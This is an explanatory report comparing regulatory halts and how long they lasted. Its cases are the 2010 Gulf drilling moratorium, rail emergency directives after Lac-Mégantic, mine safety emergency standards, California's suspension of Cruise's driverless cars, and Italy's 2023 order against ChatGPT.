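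Drilling did not resume when the moratorium formally ended. Before the spill, Interior had taken about two weeks to process a permit. In February 2011, four months after the moratorium ended, it still seemed not to have acted on any application for the kind of well the moratorium had covered. Ensco, which owned drilling rigs, went to court over five applications that had been pending for four to nine months.

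Interior blamed the delay on a staff shortage and the demands of the new rules. Feldman, who heard this case too, found some delay understandable, but not this much. "Where there should be a queue, there is instead an untended pile," he wrote in *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (E.D. La. 2011). The act sets no deadline for drilling permits, but it gives Interior 30 days to decide on the exploration plans that precede them. Feldman applied that limit to the permits and on 17 February ordered Interior to decide all five applications within 30 days.

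Interior approved its first such permit on 28 February, for Noble Energy, which had by then arranged access to equipment for containing a blowout. This suggests that the containment requirement had also delayed permits. When Salazar lifted the moratorium, he required every operator to show that it had containment equipment available, but Interior was still working out how operators could prove this.

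| Interval | Counting from | Counting to | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Explosion | Order of 28 May 2010 | 38 |
| Length of halt | Order | Formal lifting, 12 October 2010 | 137 |
| Length of halt | Order | First permit, 28 February 2011 | 276 |
| Time to law | Explosion | Interim drilling rule announced, 30 September 2010 | 163 |
| Time to law | Explosion | Final drilling rule, August 2012 | About 855 |

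The actual halt therefore lasted at least twice as long as the official one. Even 276 days understates how long drilling took to return to general use, because that count ends with a single permit. Ensco's suit eventually covered nine permit applications. Interior had granted three by 10 May 2011, when Feldman gave it 30 days to decide the other six, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Orders Action on 6 Gulf Drilling Permits* (2011).

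### What the moratorium cost

The presidential Oil Spill Commission's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue* records that Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana told the commission the moratorium could become a greater economic disaster than the spill itself. The Interior Department estimated early on that the Gulf coast could temporarily lose 23,000 jobs. In September the inter-agency report lowered this to between 8,000 and 12,000, and put the fall in drilling operators' spending at $1.8 billion over six months. According to the report, the job estimate was lower because most companies had kept their crews, whereas earlier studies had assumed they would dismiss everyone.

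The estimate was also lower because of how the report treated lost spending. Economists use a multiplier to estimate how many jobs depend on the money that rig companies and their workers would have spent. The report assumed that the moratorium would have only 40 to 60 percent of the usual effect. Knowledge Problem's *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* puts the total without that assumption at nearly 20,000 jobs. Some reduction makes sense because workers who are still being paid keep spending, but according to the report, it was not known how large the reduction should be.

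The early employment figures supported the lower estimate. In the five Louisiana parishes most dependent on offshore drilling, employment rose by 0.7 percent from April to July. By mid-September only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment insurance because of the moratorium. But BP was hiring clean-up workers in the same places, and self-employed workers could not claim unemployment insurance. The estimate also covered only the planned six-month moratorium, not the wait for permits that followed. By February 2011 Ensco had sent one rig to French Guiana.

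The industry's own figure was close. The American Energy Alliance commissioned a forecast from Joseph Mason, a finance professor at Louisiana State University, who predicted that the Gulf states would lose 8,000 jobs and $2.1 billion in economic activity, according to The Hayride's *Author estimates economic after-effects could be worse*. The two sides disagreed more about whether the halt was worth it. The Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010) called the spill a "likely low-probability event" that did not justify stopping everyone. Salazar replied that another spill would cost more than the suspension.

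Salazar's comparison left out how likely another spill was. If a spill would cost $40 billion and a halt $2 billion, the halt would have to reduce the chance of a spill by at least 5 percentage points to pay for itself. Deepwater blowouts had been rare, so a halt of a few months would be hard to justify on this basis, though less so while there was no equipment to clean up a second spill. Salazar did not attempt the calculation, and the act did not require him to.

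### Santa Barbara and the limits of a suspension

The Interior Department had halted offshore drilling after a spill once before. On 28 January 1969, a Union Oil well blew out in the Santa Barbara Channel, six miles off California. Ten days later, the interior secretary suspended all activity on that lease and certain others while the department studied the environmental risks. In 1971, after the studies were complete, the secretary refused to let Union and its three partners install a third platform, which the department had approved before the spill. The companies, which had paid more than $61 million for the lease, sued.

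Choy (1975), in *Union Oil Company of California v. Morton*, distinguished a suspension from a seizure. A lease is property, so if Interior refused the platform indefinitely, it would be taking part of that property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. Congress could authorise such a taking, but it had not done so, and an indefinite suspension was therefore beyond the secretary's power. A suspension was valid if it would end with an event or new information that Interior could expect within a reasonable time.

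Choy looked at the secretary's reasons for the suspension and set no maximum number of days. Earthquake risk and the lack of good clean-up equipment could justify a suspension, because further study or better technology might resolve them. He rejected the platform's ugliness and its effect on fishing as reasons, because Interior had known about both when it sold the lease and time would not change them. He sent the case back to the trial court for a fuller explanation. Salazar's second order would have fitted this test well, since it had an end date and a list of what he expected to learn by then.

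Interior also used a suspension to give Congress time to legislate. In April 1971 it stopped work on eleven other leases in the channel, where drilling had not begun, while Congress considered a bill to cancel them and compensate the companies. Duniway (1974), in *Gulf Oil Corporation v. Morton*, upheld the suspension, reasoning that it made little sense to risk a spill from wells that the companies might soon have to abandon. But he held that it lost its justification on 18 October 1972, when the fourth session of Congress to receive the proposal adjourned without acting. "Four tries are enough," he wrote. In November 1973, during the energy crisis, Interior withdrew its support for the bill.

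Congress amended the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act in 1978, more than nine years after the spill, and added the language on threats of harm that Salazar relied on in 2010.

From the early 1980s, Congress restricted new offshore drilling by adding a clause to the Interior Department's annual budget law that barred it from spending money on leasing certain areas of seabed. The first clause covered waters off California, and later ones extended the ban to most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts and part of the eastern Gulf of Mexico. Companies with existing leases could keep drilling. Each ban expired with the budget after a year, but Congress kept renewing it for more than a quarter of a century.

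The congressional ban was a clause in a spending law that the government needed every year, so a president who wanted to end the ban by veto would have had to reject the whole law. Without that obstacle, Gersen's theory of temporary laws suggests that opponents would have blocked a renewal before 2008. In the summer of that year petrol passed $4 a gallon and President George W. Bush lifted a separate presidential ban on leasing. In September Congress left the clause out of its spending law, and the ban lapsed without a repeal.

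## Emergency orders on railways and in mines that lasted until a rule replaced them

In July 2013 an oil train destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Seventeen days later, on 23 July, Canada's transport department, Transport Canada, restricted how railways could leave trains unattended and ordered them to draft permanent rules to replace the restrictions. The US Interior Department also wrote new rules during its 2010 drilling moratorium, but no law required it to. The law does give the American mine safety regulator a deadline of nine months to replace an emergency standard with a permanent one, and gives the regulator for most other workplaces six months.

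These orders barely qualify as halts. They stopped certain practices, such as leaving an oil train unattended on a main line, but the trains kept running and the mines stayed open.

### Canada's directives after Lac-Mégantic

On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, about seven miles from Lac-Mégantic. He set seven hand brakes and the locomotives' air brakes, then left for the night. A locomotive later caught fire, and firefighters shut it down. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation R14-04*, that locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes, and the air leaked off in less than an hour. The hand brakes alone could not hold the train. It reached 65 miles an hour before 63 tank cars derailed in the town, and 47 people died.

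The transport minister's power came from section 33 of the Railway Safety Act, as set out in Justice Canada's *Minister may send emergency directives* (2013). The minister need only be "of the opinion" that there is an immediate threat to safe railway operations, and must give reasons. A directive can forbid a practice that complies with every existing rule, and it overrides any conflicting rule. It can last up to six months, and the minister can renew it for up to six more, but apparently only once, because the renewal clause does not apply to a directive already renewed.

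Transport Canada (2013) acknowledged in its directive to every railway that the cause of the accident was still unknown. Railways had to lock the cabs of unattended locomotives and remove the reverser, the handle that sets a locomotive's direction. They had to follow their own instructions on hand brakes and, for stops of an hour or less, also set the air brakes. Trains carrying dangerous goods in tank cars needed at least two crew members and could not be left unattended on a main track. The directive would expire on 31 December.

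The Railway Association of Canada, an industry group, submitted draft rules on 20 November. Transport Canada approved them on 26 December, 173 days after the accident and five days before the directive expired. CTV News' *Federal government quietly adopts new safety rules drafted by rail industry* reported that the department made no announcement. On 1 January, Transport Canada issued a new directive for companies outside the association.

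The expiry date produced permanent rules quickly, but they were weaker than the directive. They kept the two-person crew and dropped the ban on leaving dangerous goods unattended. The Railway Association of Canada's *New Rail Safety Rules* explained that a crew could now leave a train on air brakes alone for up to two hours if the slope was no steeper than 1.25 percent. The slope at Nantes was 1.2 percent. The association argued that air brakes held pressure for 5.7 hours on average, and the engineer at Nantes had not set the separate air brakes on the tank cars. But an average is a poor basis for such a rule when the air brakes at Nantes failed within an hour.

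In August 2014 the safety board published its investigation and recommended physical defences against runaway trains, such as devices that derail a moving car before it reaches the main line. On 29 October Transport Canada issued a second directive, which required extra physical defences and a standard chart of how many hand brakes to set. It again ordered the industry to write permanent rules, this time within 180 days. That deadline fell two days before the directive was first due to expire, which left the department almost no time to review the draft. The department kept the directive in effect until the new Rule 112 replaced it on 14 October 2015 (Transport Canada, 2015). The Lac-Mégantic train weighed more than 10,000 tons, and the new rule requires 26 hand brakes, plus those on the leading locomotives, for a train of 10,000 to 14,000 tons on a 1 percent slope.

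The department could also get around the six-month limit by issuing a new directive when the old one ran out. From 23 April 2014 it limited "key trains", broadly those with at least 20 tank cars of dangerous goods or one of toxic gas, to 50 miles an hour, or 40 in metropolitan areas. It kept such restrictions in place for almost 22 months through at least seven directives. In the one issued in April 2015, *Emergency Directive Pursuant to Section 33 of the Railway Safety Act*, Transport Canada justified the directive partly on the ground that it had not yet approved a permanent rule. By that reasoning, the regulator could prolong the emergency by taking longer to approve the rule.

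The delay improved the rule. Transport Canada's *Emergency Directive and Rules Respecting Key Trains and Key Routes Comparison Table* compares the last directive with the rule that replaced it on 19 February 2016. The directive required one risk assessment of each major route, while the rule requires a new one at least every three years and makes companies consider the concerns of local governments.

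### The American order, which had no expiry date

The US Federal Railroad Administration issued Emergency Order 28 on 2 August 2013, 27 days after the derailment. The agency can issue such an order when an unsafe condition or practice causes an emergency that risks death, injury or significant environmental harm. The order could stay in force until the agency withdrew it.

The accident had happened in another country, but the Federal Railroad Administration had evidence about American railways. Its *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Attendance and Securement* (2013) reported that the agency's inspectors had recorded nearly 4,950 violations of its rules on securing parked trains since January 2010. Salazar had offered no comparable evidence about other rigs when he first stopped deepwater drilling.

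The order covered trains with at least 20 cars of flammable liquids and certain other dangerous goods, or five tank cars of materials that are poisonous to inhale. A railway could not leave such a train unattended on a main line outside a yard until it had a written plan listing the places where it would do so and the reasons this was safe. The agency did not approve these plans in advance, but if it found one inadequate, it could require the railway to keep staff with its trains until the railway corrected the plan. Crews had to lock the cab or remove the reverser, and tell a dispatcher how many hand brakes they had set. If firefighters had been on or under a train, a qualified employee had to check it before the railway left it unattended again. Violations could bring fines of up to $105,000.

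On 27 August, at the request of two railway associations, the agency adjusted the order to let crews who were busy moving cars leave equipment without calling the dispatcher, provided they set the brakes properly. Two days later it convened an advisory committee of railways, unions, shippers and others to work on permanent rules. The committee approved its recommendations in April 2014, and the agency proposed a rule that September. The final rule, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Securement of Unattended Equipment* (2015), was published on 6 August and took effect on 5 October, when the order ended.

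The American agency therefore took 761 days from the derailment to issue a final rule, more than four times as long as Canada took to approve its first one. Canada's deadline led to an earlier rule, but Canada had to replace that rule, and the second version took effect nine days after the American one.

### Sago and the nine-month deadline

On 2 January 2006 an explosion in the Sago coal mine in West Virginia trapped 13 miners. Twelve died, most of them from carbon monoxide while they waited for rescuers. A fire at the Aracoma Alma mine, also in West Virginia, killed two more miners on 19 January.

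Under section 101(b) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, the Mine Safety and Health Administration can issue an emergency temporary standard if miners face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. The agency does not have to seek comments first or show good cause for skipping them. The emergency text also serves as the proposal for a permanent rule, and the agency must issue that rule within nine months.

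The agency issued the emergency standard on 9 March 2006, 66 days after the Sago explosion. It was the third issued under the act, according to EHS Today's *MSHA Issues Emergency Standard on Mine Evacuation* (2006). The standard required coal mines to store more portable breathing devices and to train miners in evacuation and in using the devices. It also required all mines to report serious accidents within 15 minutes.

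Congress still legislated after the emergency standard took effect. On 20 May a third disaster, an explosion at the Darby mine in Kentucky, killed five miners, and four days later the Senate passed the Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response Act, or MINER Act. President George W. Bush signed it on 15 June, 164 days after Sago. The act went further than the standard by requiring underground coal mines to have emergency response plans and, within three years, wireless communication and tracking systems. It is hard to tell what Congress would have done without the Darby explosion.

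The regulator extended its comment period to 29 June at the public's request, which gave people two weeks to comment after the act became law. The final rule, the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Emergency Mine Evacuation* (2006), appeared on 8 December, one day before the deadline. According to a law firm's summary quoted in International Mining, the rule made the coal mine requirements permanent with minor changes but altered the reporting requirements more significantly.

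A single rule that arrives a day early might be a coincidence, but the agency's other emergency standards since 2000 followed a similar pattern:

| Subject of emergency standard | Published | Nine months ended | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | 12 December 2002 | 12 September 2003 | 9 September 2003 |
| Evacuation after Sago | 9 March 2006 | 9 December 2006 | 8 December 2006 |
| Seals on abandoned areas | 22 May 2007 | 22 February 2008 | 18 April 2008 |
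| Rock dust, which keeps coal dust from exploding | 23 September 2010 | 23 June 2011 | 21 June 2011 |

The agency finished three of the four rules within three days of the deadline, so the deadline almost certainly determined how fast it worked. Interior had no such deadline for its interim drilling rule and took almost two years to make it final.

The final rule on seals, the walls that close off disused parts of a mine, came eight weeks after the Mine Act's nine-month deadline. The MINER Act had set a separate deadline of December 2007 for stronger seals. Occupational Health & Safety's *Emergency Standard Requires Much Stronger Underground Coal Mine Seals* (2007) reported that the emergency standard came seven months before that date. The final rule came four months after it. Miners kept their protection in the meantime because, under the Mine Act, an emergency standard stays in effect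 until a permanent one replaces it, even if the agency misses the nine-month deadline.

### Why OSHA's emergency standards fail more often

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most other American workplaces, has a very similar power under a 1970 act. It too must find grave danger and show that an emergency standard is necessary, and it has six months to issue the permanent rule.

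OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983. By the Supreme Court's count in 2022, six were challenged in court, and only one of those was upheld in full.

The last of the nine concerned asbestos, a fibre that causes cancer decades after people inhale it. In November 1983 OSHA cut the amount allowed in workplace air from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.5. It estimated that six months under the lower limit would eventually save about 80 lives. An industry association sued, and a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the standard down in March 1984.

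The court considered only the harm that the standard could prevent during its six months. It accepted that 80 deaths could amount to a grave danger but doubted the estimate, which OSHA had extrapolated from much heavier exposures and had not opened to public comment. The court also found that OSHA had not shown that the emergency standard was necessary, because OSHA could have gained much of the benefit by enforcing its existing respirator rule. OSHA then went through ordinary rulemaking and in June 1986 set a permanent limit of 0.2, stricter than the one the court had rejected.

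An emergency standard can therefore be harder to defend in court because it lasts only a short time. A worker's risk from asbestos builds up over a career, and six months is a small part of a career. A mine can explode in any week, so the mine regulator can more easily show that miners need protection before it finishes the permanent rule. This explanation is incomplete, since courts also blocked OSHA's emergency standards on commercial diving and farm pesticides, where the harm could be immediate.

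In 1974, OSHA met the six-month deadline for vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, a day early. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency issued an emergency standard for health care in June 2021, withdrew most of it that December because it could not finish the permanent version in time, and abandoned the permanent version in 2025. In January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's other pandemic standard, which required large employers to have workers vaccinated or tested.

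### Whether milder orders last longer

The rail and mine orders let companies keep operating, which might explain why they stayed in force until permanent rules replaced them. OSHA's asbestos standard counts against this explanation, because it closed no factories and the court still struck it down. The FAA, by contrast, grounded every 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months.

Low cost probably helped the railway orders last. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that its final rule would cost the industry only about $87,000 over 20 years and save it more than $1 million, mostly by reducing record-keeping. Regulators also dropped some of the more burdensome requirements, as Canada did with its ban on leaving dangerous goods unattended.

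More importantly, a regulator can turn an order on how to park a train or equip a mine into a permanent rule almost word for word. Nobody intended to ban deepwater drilling for good, so Salazar's moratorium had no text that could become a permanent rule, and Interior had to write its standards for wells and blowout preventers separately.

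## California's suspension of Cruise's driverless cars

In October 2023 California stopped Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, from running cars without drivers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended two of Cruise's permits 22 days after one of the company's cars dragged an injured pedestrian. Cruise could use the roads only while it held the DMV's permits, so the DMV did not have to find out what was wrong with the software or write an emergency standard, as the mine regulator had done after Sago.

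### The collision and the missing footage

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. As Fortune (2024) reported, the car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, severely injuring her.

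Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of this from another government agency, asked for the missing footage and received it on 13 October.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, its staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, and the evidence did not establish that they meant to mislead regulators in that day's briefings. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The review also doesn't resolve the DMV's whole complaint, because Cruise could have mentioned the dragging whether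 or not the video played properly.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, received the full video on 3 October. But according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise also left the dragging out of the written crash reports it filed that day and on 11 October. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, requested video on 5 October. A CPUC employee declared that Cruise responded two weeks later with footage of the dragging.

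### Why the permit made the halt quick

A 2012 California law requires companies to get approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before running self-driving cars on public roads, and lets the DMV set the conditions. The DMV's rules for driverless cars, in force since April 2018, also set out when it can withdraw approval. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited four of these provisions. Two applied to Cruise's deployment permit, which allowed it to serve the public, and two to its driverless testing permit.

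| Permit | Ground for suspension | What the DMV relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The vehicles are not safe for public operation | The car moved with a pedestrian underneath |
| Deployment | The company misrepresented safety information | Cruise's failure to disclose that movement |
| Driverless testing | An act or omission makes testing an unreasonable risk | The same failure to disclose |
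| Driverless testing | Safety on the road requires immediate suspension | The same movement |

The DMV said only that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a collision involves a pedestrian. In a companion order, the California DMV (2023) applied this reasoning to Cruise's test cars, although the car in the collision had been running under the deployment permit. Judge Feldman had rejected a similar inference from one oil rig to 33 others in 2010. The DMV's inference had better support because the cars shared their software, and Cruise later reported that all 950 copies of its driverless version had the fault.

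Both orders took effect immediately. Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the deployment permit and 60 days to request one on the testing permit. The DMV would have to hold the deployment hearing within 21 days of a request. Neither request would pause the suspension. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran in violation of the orders. According to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023), Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning and stopped its driverless service.

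The suspension had no end date and would last until Cruise showed the DMV that it had fixed the deficiencies. Cruise could still test cars with safety drivers, who can take over when the software makes a mistake.

A serious weakness of the permit system was that the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but could not restrict one. On 10 August 2023, the utilities commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (CPUC, 2023) approved an expansion of Cruise's driverless passenger service. Within a week, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that had its emergency lights on. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777* (2024) recounts that the DMV did not want to shut the company down over this, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet voluntarily. A regulator that can only suspend or revoke a permit may wait to act until an accident is bad enough to justify it. The DMV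 had taken a permit from only one other company, Pony.ai, after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021.

### What each agency could stop

Cruise needed permission from the DMV to run self-driving cars on California's roads and from the CPUC to carry passengers in them. CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2024) lists three Cruise passenger programmes as suspended from 24 October 2023, the date of the DMV's orders. One of these programmes used cars with safety drivers, which Cruise could still test under its DMV permit but could no longer use to carry passengers under that programme.

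San Francisco could only ask the state to act. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu welcomed the suspension and again urged the California Public Utilities Commission to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion.

NHTSA sets design standards for vehicles nationwide, investigates defects and can order recalls. It does not license robotaxi services, and it had no safety standard specific to self-driving cars. It opened an investigation of Cruise on 16 October, 13 days after it received the full video, and had not stopped any cars when California acted. NHTSA could have sought a recall only after establishing a defect, while the DMV could suspend Cruise first and leave the company to show that its cars were safe.

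Federal law limits what a state can require of a car's design. Where a federal safety standard exists, a state may not set a different one on the same subject. Suspending a permit probably carries less legal risk for a state than setting a design standard, because a suspension concerns who may operate on the state's roads.

### The nationwide pause and the recall

California's orders did not apply in other states, but on 26 October Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. It had spent the three weeks up to 23 October studying whether the fault could recur, and had kept running the cars with the faulty software during that time.

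Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with NHTSA on 7 November. It had written an update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. Cruise and General Motors owned all the vehicles, so there were no outside owners to notify, and Cruise could send the update over the internet. It had already updated the cars that had safety drivers and promised to update the driverless ones before they ran again.

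The recall therefore didn't stop any cars. It was more like the repair that ends an aircraft grounding, though it didn't require taking anything apart. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, a fleet driving the 61.5 million miles that its rival Waymo covered in California between 2023 and September 2025 would have had roughly one to six such collisions.

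Cruise had a software fix within 14 days of the suspension, but it never regained its driverless permits. The DMV had also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and an update could not resolve that because the DMV would still have needed a reason to trust what the company told it about the new software.

### Penalties, a partial return and General Motors' exit

Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24 percent. In June 2024 the CPUC imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report regularly on its software updates, traffic violations and safety measurements. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Department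 of Justice. The fine was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors put a charge on hold while the company meets set conditions. Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent concerned the oral briefings of 3 October, so it doesn't contradict the charge.

These penalties came to about $2.1 million, probably trivial compared with the cost of losing the driverless business. Cruise had also stopped operating cars with safety drivers on board. It resumed doing so on 14 May 2024, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024). CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reported testing in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas.

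On 10 December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It kept the technology for Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system for private cars. NHTSA closed its investigation on 14 January 2025, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had ceased business operations and that none of its self-driving software was in use on public roads.

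| Interval | Counting from | Counting to | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Collision | Suspension | 22 |
| Time to halt | DMV's receipt of the full video | Suspension | 11 |
| Length of halt | Suspension | Supervised driving in other states | 203 |
| Length of halt | Suspension | General Motors' exit | At least 413, with no driverless return |
| Time to law | Collision | State statute | 361 |
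| Time to law | Collision | DMV's revised rules | 939 |

The 413 days are a minimum, because Cruise had not met the condition for ending the suspension when General Motors gave up, and nobody can know how much longer the DMV would have waited. Medical researchers have the same problem when a patient leaves a trial early. They record how long they observed the patient but don't count the departure as a recovery. Comparisons of halts should treat Cruise's suspension the same way, because averaging in 413 days as a completed halt would make suspensions look shorter than they are.

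The orders named only Cruise, and Waymo kept running, so driverless taxis as a whole were never halted in California. By September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in the state. The suspension probably contributed to Cruise's end by keeping it out of San Francisco while Waymo grew, but General Motors might have closed Cruise anyway because of the expense.

### The statute and the revised rules

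California passed a law on driverless cars, AB 1777, on 27 September 2024. Its author, Assemblymember Phil Ting, had first proposed letting police ticket the companies for traffic violations. Mission Local reported that he dropped the proposal because tickets were legally unworkable and would have become a cost of doing business. The act instead lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must pass to the DMV. It also requires makers of driverless cars to keep an emergency phone line, and lets emergency officials order the cars out of an area.

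The act was only partly a response to the October collision. *Ting's Legislation to Improve Public Safety When Autonomous Vehicles Operate* (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, 2024) describes the bill as a "direct response" to problems in San Francisco and gives the dragging as one example among several. The others include cars that blocked traffic, obstructed firefighters and drove into crime scenes. City officials had complained about such incidents since January 2023, and the act mostly addresses those complaints. An emergency phone line would not have stopped the car from dragging someone for 20 feet, and the notice system would not have made Cruise show the whole video. Waymo's cars also remained on the same streets after Cruise's suspension, so the pressure for a law continued.

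The DMV took longer to revise its own rules. It held workshops in 2023, released a draft in August 2024, formally proposed the rules in April 2025, amended them twice after public comments and adopted them on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department's existing powers allowed only a complete stop. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, hours or area, or require safety drivers, without suspending the whole permit. It can impose a restriction immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard.

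This new power stems more from the fire truck crash in August 2023 than from the dragging in October. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) compares the power to the fleet reduction that Cruise had accepted voluntarily. Other changes fit the October case better. Companies must now send the DMV crash reports for cars in public service as well as test cars, and the DMV can act against a permit if a company doesn't answer its request for information. The revision also served a purpose unrelated to Cruise by lifting California's ban on self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) pointed to self-driving trucks in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas. The new rules leave the CPUC's separate robotaxi requirements unchanged, according to Covington's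 *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Some of the rules took effect at once, but the notices and the phone line, which companies must answer within 30 seconds, were not required until 1 July 2026. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, more than a year after AB 1777 became law, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get stalled cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

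The notices carry no set penalty, and the committee found it unclear what the DMV would do with them. A company normally has 72 hours to forward a notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so it still depends on companies to report their own violations, although Cruise showed in 2023 that a company might leave out the worst part of an incident.

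## National blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

California could stop Cruise's cars by suspending a permit, but chatbots don't need permits. Governments trying to halt them have instead used laws on personal data or illegal internet content, much as the FDA used a labelling offence against Elixir Sulfanilamide. Italy halted ChatGPT for 29 days in 2023 because of how its American maker, OpenAI, handled personal data. In 2025 Italy issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, but people there could still use the website more than ten months later. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children.

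### Why privacy regulators could act first

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU, and it governs almost anything they do with information about an identifiable person. A chatbot's maker usually handles such information when it trains the model on text that mentions real people, and again when it processes what users type. No EU statute on AI was in force in March 2023, when Italy issued its order against ChatGPT. Il Foglio (2023) observed that the order reminded the public that Europe's privacy law already contained rules for AI.

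Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets each country's data-protection regulator impose a temporary or definitive limit on the processing of personal data, including a ban. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so a company that may not process Italians' data can hardly serve them, even though this power does not let the regulator order it to switch off a model. Article 58 sets no maximum length for a ban and does not require proof that anyone has been hurt.

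A company with a base in the EU answers mainly to its lead authority, the regulator of the country where that base is. In an emergency, Article 66 lets another country's regulator act at once to protect people's rights, but only within its own territory and for no more than three months. That regulator can then ask the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, for an urgent decision.

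These limits did not apply to Italy in March 2023. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so any national regulator could act against it under Article 58 (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026).

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, began investigating after press reports of the incident, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority's president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued the order alone, under an internal rule for matters too urgent to wait for a meeting of its four-member board. The order would have lapsed unless the board ratified it within about a month, which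 it did on 8 April.

The bug had prompted the investigation, but the order was based mostly on other problems. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, but the company did not check their ages, so children could receive unsuitable answers. The order gave OpenAI 20 days to respond.

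All four problems probably dated from ChatGPT's launch the previous November. Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer whom Benedetto (2023) quoted in a mailing-list discussion, objected that the order never explained why the matter was too urgent to wait for the board to meet. The criticism is fair. A US court held in the phenformin case that an old problem can still justify an urgent order, but the government in that case had produced a new estimate of how many people the drug was killing, and the Garante offered nothing comparable.

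OpenAI did not contest the order in court. It blocked users in Italy, wrote to the Garante on 3 April and met the board by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante issued a second order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models
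- show users in Italy a privacy notice before they registered or when they first returned
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest" instead
- let users object to training on their data, if it chose legitimate interest
- let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, object to its use of data obtained from third parties
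- let people correct false information about themselves, or have their data deleted if correction was technically impossible
- ask users in Italy for their age and exclude those who said they were under 18.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. It also had to submit a plan for checking users' ages properly by 31 May and start carrying it out by 30 September.

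ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the first order. The halt was short because OpenAI could meet the first seven conditions by changing its website and legal documents, without retraining the model. The condition on false information, for instance, allowed for OpenAI being unable to correct what the model produced. The age check was also weak, since a 12-year-old could claim to be 18.

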